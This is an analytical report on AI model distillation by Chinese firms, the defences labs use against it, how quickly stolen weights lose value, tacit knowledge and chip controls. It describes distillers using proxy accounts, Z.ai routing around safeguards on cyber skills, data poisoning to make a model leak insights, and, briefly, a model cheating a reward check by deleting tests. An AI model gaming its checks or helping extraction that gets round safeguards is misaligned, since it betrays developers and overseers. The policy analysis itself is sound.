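Some of this traffic was used for more than collecting training data. Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its Kimi models. It said Alibaba had also used Claude to build its training software.

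Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot check its logs. It based its February attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns that month, according to Toner's Senate testimony.

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, took up the accusation in a memo that described "industrial-scale" campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. But he accepted that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

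On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies wrote that the distillation campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered them.

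None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. This defends distillation in general but doesn't answer the charge of fraudulent accounts. Privately, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

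### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main factor, and says public information doesn't show how much it contributes.

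The amount of data gives a rough check. Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, but if each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly fifty times as many. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would total only 300 million tokens, or about 1/50,000 of V3's training data. The exchanges may have been much longer, because Anthropic has since reported turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, though much of that was probably text the distillers sent rather than text Claude wrote.

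So distillation on this scale could not replace pre-training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge, but it could matter a great deal in later rounds of training. Alibaba allegedly collected nearly 200 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in its own experiment with R1. Distillation is also cheap, since 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's output price. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it attracts developers short of chips because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

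The Chinese companies have also published methods that others can test. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, without worked examples from a teacher model. Its score on the competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek has acknowledged that its base model's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned from a rival indirectly. Moonshot adapted Muon, a training method that other researchers had tried on smaller models, and reported that its version needed about half as much compute as the standard method.

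The agencies said, fairly, that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covered only the final training and excluded earlier research and experiments, which usually cost more. The figure was therefore a poor measure of DeepSeek's efficiency even if DeepSeek distilled nothing.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American data and once without. Only the Chinese companies could do this for their own models, and none has published such a result. The available evidence suggests that distillation saved them time and money in teaching reasoning and programming, but that they could not have used it without strong base models of their own.

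### Keeping up without taking the lead

A student model that only copies its teacher's answers will usually end up somewhat worse than the teacher, and it cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought that advancing beyond the present limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

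This limit applies to distillation by itself. A follower can combine answers from several teachers, discard the wrong ones, and improve the student by reinforcement learning. It can also use the chips it has saved for its own research. A follower could overtake the leader this way, but it would then be doing much of the same work.

### What the defences cost customers

Distillers collect the model's ordinary answers, so the isolated networks and encrypted chips that protect weights do not stop them. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help much either. At four bytes per token, 300 billion tokens come to 1.2 terabytes. That is slightly more than the weights file of Mistral Large 4, but a large commercial service routinely sends out that much text.

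Developers instead try to recognise distillers and hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Two classifiers, programs trained to spot extraction attempts, screen requests for hidden reasoning. New accounts can no longer edit certain earlier parts of a conversation with Anthropic's newest models, and the company sometimes bans linked accounts within two hours.

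KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that nobody has audited Anthropic's estimate of a 90 to 99% reduction in attacks, and that the estimate covers only Anthropic's own platform. A distiller may have moved to another supplier. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy the cyberattack skills of Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model. A US government centre later rated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities so far. Anthropic admits that it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

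These defences also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic says its filters block under 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean almost 1,000 in every million. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so an innocent customer may have to pay for a request that gets no answer. Some developers had to rewrite software that relied on the old way of handling reasoning. Anthropic says it has also given up significant revenue.

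The three agencies' September advisory also makes a more troubling suggestion, that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could ruin a distiller's training data, but The Next Web notes that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Such a customer would not know to complain, as a blocked customer would.

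## How long does a stolen model keep its value?

How long a stolen model keeps its value depends on how fast everyone else's models improve. The copy will answer questions as well in ten years as it does now, but the thief has to break in again to get the better models the developer trains later. A distiller, who trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model, can switch to the rival's new model soon after it comes out, as MiniMax did with Claude.

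### Nuclear material barely ages

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and U-235 has one of about 700 million years. In fifty years, 8 kg of plutonium-239 loses about 11 grams, and 25 kg of U-235 loses about a milligram. Other parts of a warhead age faster. Many designs use tritium, a form of hydrogen, to make the explosion stronger. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so the owner has to top it up. Explosives and electronics also need replacing eventually. With this maintenance, the same plutonium can stay in service for decades.

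An old warhead also still deters. A bomb like those used in 1945 would do roughly as much damage to a city today, even if the other side has much better bombs. The owner has to deliver it, so a new missile defence could make an old missile less useful. By contrast, a company selling answers from a year-old model competes directly with the newest models.

### A simple model of depreciation

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how fast frontier models improve. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier analysis, which starts in April 2024, gives about 15.

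Suppose the frontier rises by *r* points a year and the thief's own best model is *L* months behind it. The thief steals the best model in the world and can run it at once. After *t* months, the stolen model's position is

lead over the thief's own best model = *r*(*L* − *t*)/12, and distance behind the frontier = *rt*/12

The thief gains *rL*/12 points on the day of the theft (*t* = 0). The lead is zero after *L* months, because the thief's own developers have caught up with the stolen model. The table gives the results for *r* between 14 and 15.

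| | Thief 4 months behind | Thief 18 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the day of the theft | 4.7 to 5 points | 21 to 22.5 points |
| Lead over the thief's own best model after 4 months | None | 16.3 to 17.5 points |
| Time until the thief's own model catches up | 4 months | 18 months |

Five points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released four months later. Twenty-one points is the difference between GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of May 2024, and GPT-5. A thief who is further behind gains more and keeps the advantage for longer. The lead summed over the whole period is *rL*²/24, so a lag 4.5 times as long makes the total benefit about 20 times as large.

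Any delay in copying the file or getting it to run reduces the benefit. A thief who needs 29 days to smuggle the file out in small pieces loses about a quarter of a four-month advantage, but only a twentieth of an 18-month one. A strict cap on outgoing data can stretch the copying to 18 months or more, which could wipe out either advantage.

### Do those furthest behind gain the most?

The formula suggests that the actors furthest behind gain the most from theft, but they often have the fewest chips, so they can run fewer copies of a stolen model. A lag of more than a year is common even among serious developers. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral's mid-sized Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 in April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. A developer can be behind without being short of chips. Nvidia designs the chips that most of its rivals use, yet its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored only 143.1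 in June 2026.

A larger problem with the formula is that it compares the stolen model only with what the thief could train. Most thieves could also download the best open-weight model. If that model is four months behind the frontier, a thief whose own model is 18 months behind gains about 5 points from the theft, not 21. The relevant lag is the smaller of the two. The 18-month figure would apply only if developers stopped publishing strong models, or if the thief wanted an ability that the published ones lack.

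Open-weight models also make stolen ones less attractive because they can be cheaper to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares what pairs of similarly capable models cost on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices, and a thief would pay only for chips and electricity. Still, a thief who held on to Opus 4.5 might have found an open-weight model cheaper to run within five months.

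### How far behind the followers are

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the frontier was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because it counts the open-weight model as level with the frontier if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a range of 7 to 11. That is close to the 7 or 7.5 points the formula gives for a six-month lag, and more than the roughly 5 points it gives for four months.

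Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese lag is similar to the open-weight lag. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That analysis predates the strongest Chinese models of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, a little over four months after the best American models passed that score in early March.

AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

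A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. According to CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, later tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from before those jumps.

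More recent figures are mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and about seven months for a visual reasoning test in September. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. About a week later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

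| Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| General ability, Chinese models, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

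The nine-month figure is a projection and may prove wrong. But Tom's Hardware also lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A follower can match a score from three months ago and still be far behind if the leaders' scores have just risen sharply.

It is unclear even whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests the open-weight models have been catching up. Epoch's general index put the lag at three months for 2023 to October 2025 and slightly more for 2026. Epoch thinks its method tends to understate the gap. Open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and the index leaves out models that a company keeps to itself.

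### How long a model stays the best

GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead was o1's 98 days, and the median for the 17 leaders after GPT-4, up to June 2026, was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June and still held it twelve weeks later, when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September.

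A thief who steals the leading model on its release day can therefore expect that both thief and owner will have the best model in the world for about seven weeks. The copy stays better than anything the thief could train or download for much longer, and that longer period is what matters to someone who only wants to catch up.

Seven weeks probably understates how long a real lead lasts, because Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top by scoring about 0.3 points higher, though the margin of error on GPT-4's score was several points each way. If only clear improvements counted, several of the leads would be somewhat longer. Epoch also recalculates old scores when it adds new tests, so the dates can shift a little.

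### Getting more out of a snapshot

The formula assumes the stolen model stays the same, but a thief with the weights can train it further. DeepSeek did this with its own V3, which scored 133.1 in December 2024. R1, which DeepSeek made from V3's base model mainly by reinforcement learning, scored 139.7 in January 2025. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that 6.6-point gain equals nearly six months of progress. DeepSeek's V4 Pro rose from 149.2 in April 2026 to 155.2 for the August version, faster than the frontier rose over the same months.

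If a thief could add *g* points to the stolen model in this way, its own models would need another 12*g*/*r* months to catch up. A gain like R1's would extend a four-month advantage to nearly ten months. This assumes the same training would not have improved the thief's own model just as much, which is doubtful if the thief is a competent developer. DeepSeek also had the staff, data and chips for this training, and a thief without them could not improve the stolen model this way.

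Distillation can pass some of the stolen model's ability on to the thief's next model. Someone who holds the weights can distil the model as thoroughly as its developer could, without an account that could be banned, and can make the new model small enough to run on whatever chips they have. Others will later build similarly capable small models without stealing anything. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

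Studying the design could have a longer effect. The thief can learn from the weights and the code to run them how many layers the network has, how the layers connect and how the developer compressed the weights. These files don't contain the training data or the record of failed experiments. But the thief can use a useful design trick in every model they train afterwards, and the trick keeps its value until other developers publish it or work it out.

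A thief could also use the stolen model for AI research. Suppose the thief is 18 months behind the frontier, both sides improve by 14 points a year, and help from the stolen model raises the thief's rate to 21. The thief's own model then matches the stolen one after 12 months instead of 18, so by the simple formula the stolen model loses its value sooner. But the thief has also cut its lag behind the frontier to 12 months, and it keeps that gain even if it deletes the stolen file. The 50% increase is an assumption, and how much present models can speed up research is disputed.

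### Models that nobody outside has seen

The public lag is measured from the day a model is released, but a thief may be able to take the model earlier. If the developer finishes a model *h* months before releasing it, a theft on the day it is finished is worth *r*(*L* + *h*)/12. With a four-month lag and three months between completion and release, that is between 8 and 9 points, compared with about 5 for a theft on release day.

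Mythos Preview is an example of the gap between having a model and releasing it. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software flaws by itself, selected partners had already been using it to find and fix them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A thief who had access to it then would have had an ability that nobody could buy or download. Developers are most likely to hold back the models they consider dangerous, so the public lag is probably least reliable for the models whose theft would be worst.

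A small gain on the general index can also come with a large gain in a specific ability. GPT-5.5 scored only about 2 points more than GPT-5.4, but AISI counted it among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began in 2023. A thief four months behind in general ability might have had none of that gain without stealing the model.

### Harms that need only a fixed level of ability

A model that is no longer updated loses commercial value because customers can get something better. Some harmful uses require only a model that is good enough, and for those it keeps its value more like an old warhead does.

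GLM-5.3 is a recent example, although nobody had to steal it. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix some time before the browser update reaches users, so attackers can work out the flaw from the fix while users are still exposed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but copies of it will still be able to do this in several years if software makers still publish fixes before users receive them.

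However, the software that a stolen model attacks can become more secure while the model stays the same. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI takes the increase as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale. Once users install the fix for a flaw, a stolen model can no longer exploit it. Better defenders could therefore make an old hacking model less useful each year. The effect will be uneven, because many organisations update their systems late or never, and attackers can study each new fix to target systems that haven't installed it.

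Defences against biological weapons would probably improve more slowly than defences against cyberattacks. A software company can send an update to millions of machines in a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best and then has to reach people. If a model could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, a stolen copy could remain a threat for years after better models had replaced it commercially.

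AISI values the lag between closed and open-weight models because it gives defenders time to prepare. A hospital or software company has perhaps four to seven months to use the best closed models to fix its systems before attackers can download something similar without safeguards. If a closed model is stolen, defenders lose that time against the thief. Even if the stolen model is out of date half a year later, the thief may do damage before then, while defenders think they are still ahead.

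### If progress speeds up

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Stealing a frontier model would gain a developer four months behind less than 3 points at the earlier rate and about 5 at the later one. At the later rate, though, the stolen copy would also fall behind the newest models almost twice as fast.

The effect of another acceleration depends on whether the followers speed up too. If they do, and stay four months behind, doubling the rate from 14 to 28 points a year doubles the thief's initial gain to about 9 points. If they instead stay a fixed number of points behind, a stolen model would lose its advantage in half the time. A gap of 8 points, for example, takes nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year but less than three and a half at 28.

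The followers might also fail to speed up, for example because progress came to depend on research by models that only the leaders have. With the leaders gaining 28 points a year and a follower still gaining 14, the gap would grow by 14 points a year. A stolen model that was obsolete within months could still matter a great deal if it enabled the follower to start improving at the faster rate. That would depend on how much of the research the model could do, and on whether the follower had the chips, data and people to do the rest.

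## Which inputs to AI do not come with the weights?

Someone who steals a model's weights gets one model but not the *development pipeline*, meaning the people, data, code, chips and routines that an organisation uses to produce one model after another. A thief who wants to keep up with the developer without stealing again needs a pipeline too.

### What a development pipeline contains

Apart from the chips, much of a training pipeline consists of files. Anyone can collect text from the public web, but a developer also has programs that decide which pages to discard, which to repeat and how much of each kind to include. A thief could copy these programs in seconds. The finished training text would take longer to copy. At four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V3 take up about 59 terabytes, 56 times the size of Mistral Large 4's weights file. A rival can also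 write its own filters, but it has to train many small models to find out which ones help.

For reinforcement learning, a developer needs tasks with a program that checks the result, such as broken software and a set of tests that pass only when the model has repaired it. These tasks are easy to copy too. Writing new ones takes skilled people, because a model may exploit a careless check, for example by deleting the tests, and learn to cheat rather than to program.

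Experiment records show which ideas a developer tried, at what scale, and which of them failed. They are usually small enough to copy quickly, and a researcher who changes jobs remembers the main results. A rival without them has to run the experiments itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips or, by another measure, around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in about five days, and training GPT-4 took about 20,000 times as many. But industry researchers report that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, so a record of which ideas did so could save a rival a great deal of computing.

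Running a large cluster is a separate skill. Some chips fail during a run that lasts weeks, and engineers have to find the fault and restart without losing much work. A thief can copy the software for this, but its owner wrote it for particular chips and a particular network. Hiring engineers who have done the job elsewhere is probably the quickest way to get this skill. A company that cannot hire them has to get a large cluster first and learn by operating it.

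The routines that join all this together are the hardest part to take, because no file contains all of them. They include deciding which of many promising ideas to try in the next big training run, and whose judgement to trust when two experiments give conflicting results. A rival can gain some of this knowledge by hiring one researcher, and more by hiring a whole team. Otherwise, a new organisation has to develop its own routines over several models.

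### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

In 2026 RAND followed its study of model weights with one on know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. They include ideas for pre-training, later training and running the finished model. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

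Twenty specialists in AI research and security took part, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and the others in their own time. They gave yes-or-no judgements on whether attackers could use each attack vector and whether defences could counter it. RAND turned these answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. A score made from yes-or-no answers presumably reflects how many specialists thought an attack was possible rather than how easy it would be. With only twenty people, it is also a rough measure.

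The study lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new:

- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- former employees
- *elicitation*, or drawing information out of people in conversation

The specialists at the workshop considered spying through people the most serious threat. They also thought that even amateurs could use several of the methods, such as finding exposed passwords or approaching former employees, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. An employee can also accidentally give away an insight in a conference talk.

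Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across laptops, documents, messages and people's heads, so a company cannot keep them all on a guarded server. Some are also short enough to leak quickly. A transfer limit of 100 kilobits per second would hold up the weights of Mistral Large 4 for years, but it would delay an insight that fits on a page, or about 3,000 bytes, by only a quarter of a second. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism is among the most valuable AI insights, and someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

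RAND's main proposed defence is the *compartment*, a closed group of people who can access only part of the know-how. RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five classes of attacker as the security levels for weights.

| Level | Some of what it adds | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important computers | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
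| ISL3 | Formal compartments with their own nondisclosure agreements, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Soundproof and radio-shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, remote work only from approved places | Likely to change how the organisation operates |
| ISL5 | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site | Severe, with no exceptions even when systems fail |

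These are estimates of what each level of protection would require, and do not describe what any company does. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is awkward because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The specialists disagreed about whether shielded and soundproof rooms were worth the money. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted it, while most of those from the intelligence world thought the rooms essential for defending against states.

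Stolen weights can be used at once, but a stolen insight is useless until somebody trains or runs a model with it. It can then improve every later model too. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A company that had learned of this method before its publication could have used it on everything it trained afterwards, provided it had the chips, data and engineers. A capable competitor may therefore gain more from insights than from weights, though weights are worth more to a thief without a laboratory.

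### Tacit knowledge in bomb design

*Tacit* knowledge is knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. People learn it through practice or from someone who already has it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that bomb design depends on it. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the bomb would in a sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted to build one again would have to reinvent part of the craft. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

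Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, where the physicists badly underestimated the work. According to the version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and a few secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making the detonators fire at the same instant.

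MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that computer programs of up to a million lines could not replace their judgement. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured size of the explosion. One had tried and failed to write a classified textbook of the craft. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful, and by one estimate the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. According to Gusterson (2005), without nuclear tests, even a different glue in an ageing weapon could alarm a design team.

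Britain's experience is perhaps the best evidence. More than twenty members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped to write a manual from memory for copying the plutonium bomb. The copy still took five years, longer than the original, and its final design was different. None of the mission's members knew how to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not corrode. The explosive blocks were never quite the right shape, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still took several years to master implosion.

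MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections to their own argument. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgement, but the minority who supported a ban did not deny the importance of judgement. The designers had mostly worked on sophisticated modern warheads, and simpler bombs tolerate more error. Nearly every programme had to make fissile material while it designed the weapon, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because the Soviet Union had the American design four years before its first test and spent much of that time waiting for plutonium.

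The one exception is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which could draw on the national stock of material and Los Alamos's documents. Its first two bombs fizzled in 1953, but Livermore had deliberately chosen a new type of core, so they were not failed copies. The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, which also counts against a strong version of the argument.

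Tacit knowledge can also become unnecessary when a machine can do the skilled work. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Many instruments that early bomb programmes had to build are also for sale. Iraq bought a lot of this equipment before 1991, but still had not solved its design problems when it lost the Gulf War. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it.

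A crude bomb might need much less practical skill. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how, in the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only unclassified information, and they did. Nobody built their bomb, so the experiment did not test the practical skills that the British had struggled with. But Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

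### Does AI know-how fit in a sentence?

Some of the know-how for building AI can be written down. The idea behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, was to reward a strong base model for correct answers. AI code is also a more complete set of instructions than a bomb drawing, because a copied program does the same thing on any suitable chips, while a drawing of an explosive block doesn't show how to cast it without bubbles.

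But the sentence about R1-Zero leaves out how hard the problems should be, how good the base model has to be, and what to do when training goes wrong. A developer also has to guess which methods that work in small runs will still work in large ones. That judgement resembles the weapons designers' "feel", and people probably acquire it the same way, by seeing many expensive tests succeed or fail. Few organisations can afford many large training runs, so few people get this experience.

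The lag between closed and open-weight models, usually four to seven months, suggests that missing know-how delays an experienced developer by months, not years. The delay may be longer for a less experienced one. Nvidia's lag of about eighteen months could mean that it lacked know-how, or only that it never spent as much on training as the leaders.

### Where the researchers trained and where they work

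Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research. Many of those in the United States came from China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

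Some of the few who returned to China were very influential. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and went back to found Moonshot in 2023. China is also keeping more of its own graduates. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of NeurIPS authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, and the American share fell from 59% to 42%.

DeepSeek's staff depend even less on American training. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers and found career records for 271 of them. Of these, 145 (53.5%) had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Eighty of the researchers had had some American affiliation, and they were the most cited group. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart's first version of the study, found that 63% of those with American ties had spent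 just one year in the United States.

The Hoover Institution also reports that 70% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is compatible with the 87% who stayed in the United States because the two studies started with different people, and most people who write papers for a Chinese company probably live in China. The stronger finding is that DeepSeek could recruit more than half of its known researchers without anyone leaving a foreign laboratory. Tighter American rules on visas or travel would have had little effect on those researchers.

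### Will automated research replace talent with compute?

Johnston and Zegart argue that American policy concentrates on computing and export controls when the harder contest is over talent. Their view fits the evidence from DeepSeek, which kept close to the frontier with fewer chips than its American rivals. But talent could matter less if AI systems take over the research. Scher writes that in 2026 the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. People still mattered, but he expects the balance to shift substantially toward AI within several years.

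Whether AI researchers would speed things up depends on how much computing their experiments need. Suppose that research output *R* depends on the amount of research labour *L* and the compute available for experiments *E*:

*R* = *L*ᵃ*E*¹⁻ᵃ, with *a* between 0 and 1

If *a* is ½, multiplying labour by 100 while keeping compute for experiments the same multiplies output by 10. If instead every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. Studies disagree about how severe this bottleneck is, according to Scher, and no public evidence has settled the question.

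Now suppose that copies of a model do all the research. A company with *C* chips uses a share *s* of them to run the copies and the rest for experiments, and each chip used for copies does the work of *k* researchers. Then *L* = *ksC* and *E* = (1 − *s*)*C*, so

*R* = *k*ᵃ*s*ᵃ(1 − *s*)¹⁻ᵃ*C*

For a given model and split, output is proportional to the number of chips, and human talent no longer appears in the formula. A better model still increases output by raising *k*.

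In that world, a thief who stole the weights would also get the research staff. The thief might get some of the developer's insights too, if the developer had trained the model on its own research records. RAND's ISL2 already includes controls on using insights as training data. The thief would still need chips to run the copies and test their ideas. A thief with one eight-chip server would get 1/475 of the research output of Mistral's cluster, and an experiment that took the cluster a week would take the server about nine years.

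## How are advanced chips controlled, and how well have the controls held?

Training a frontier model, or running many copies of one, requires advanced chips. The supply depends on a few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. These companies control *chokepoints*, stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Since 2022 the American government has used these chokepoints to limit which chips Chinese companies can buy and make.

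### What makes each stage hard to replace

A chip factory prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

*w* = *k*·*λ*/*NA*

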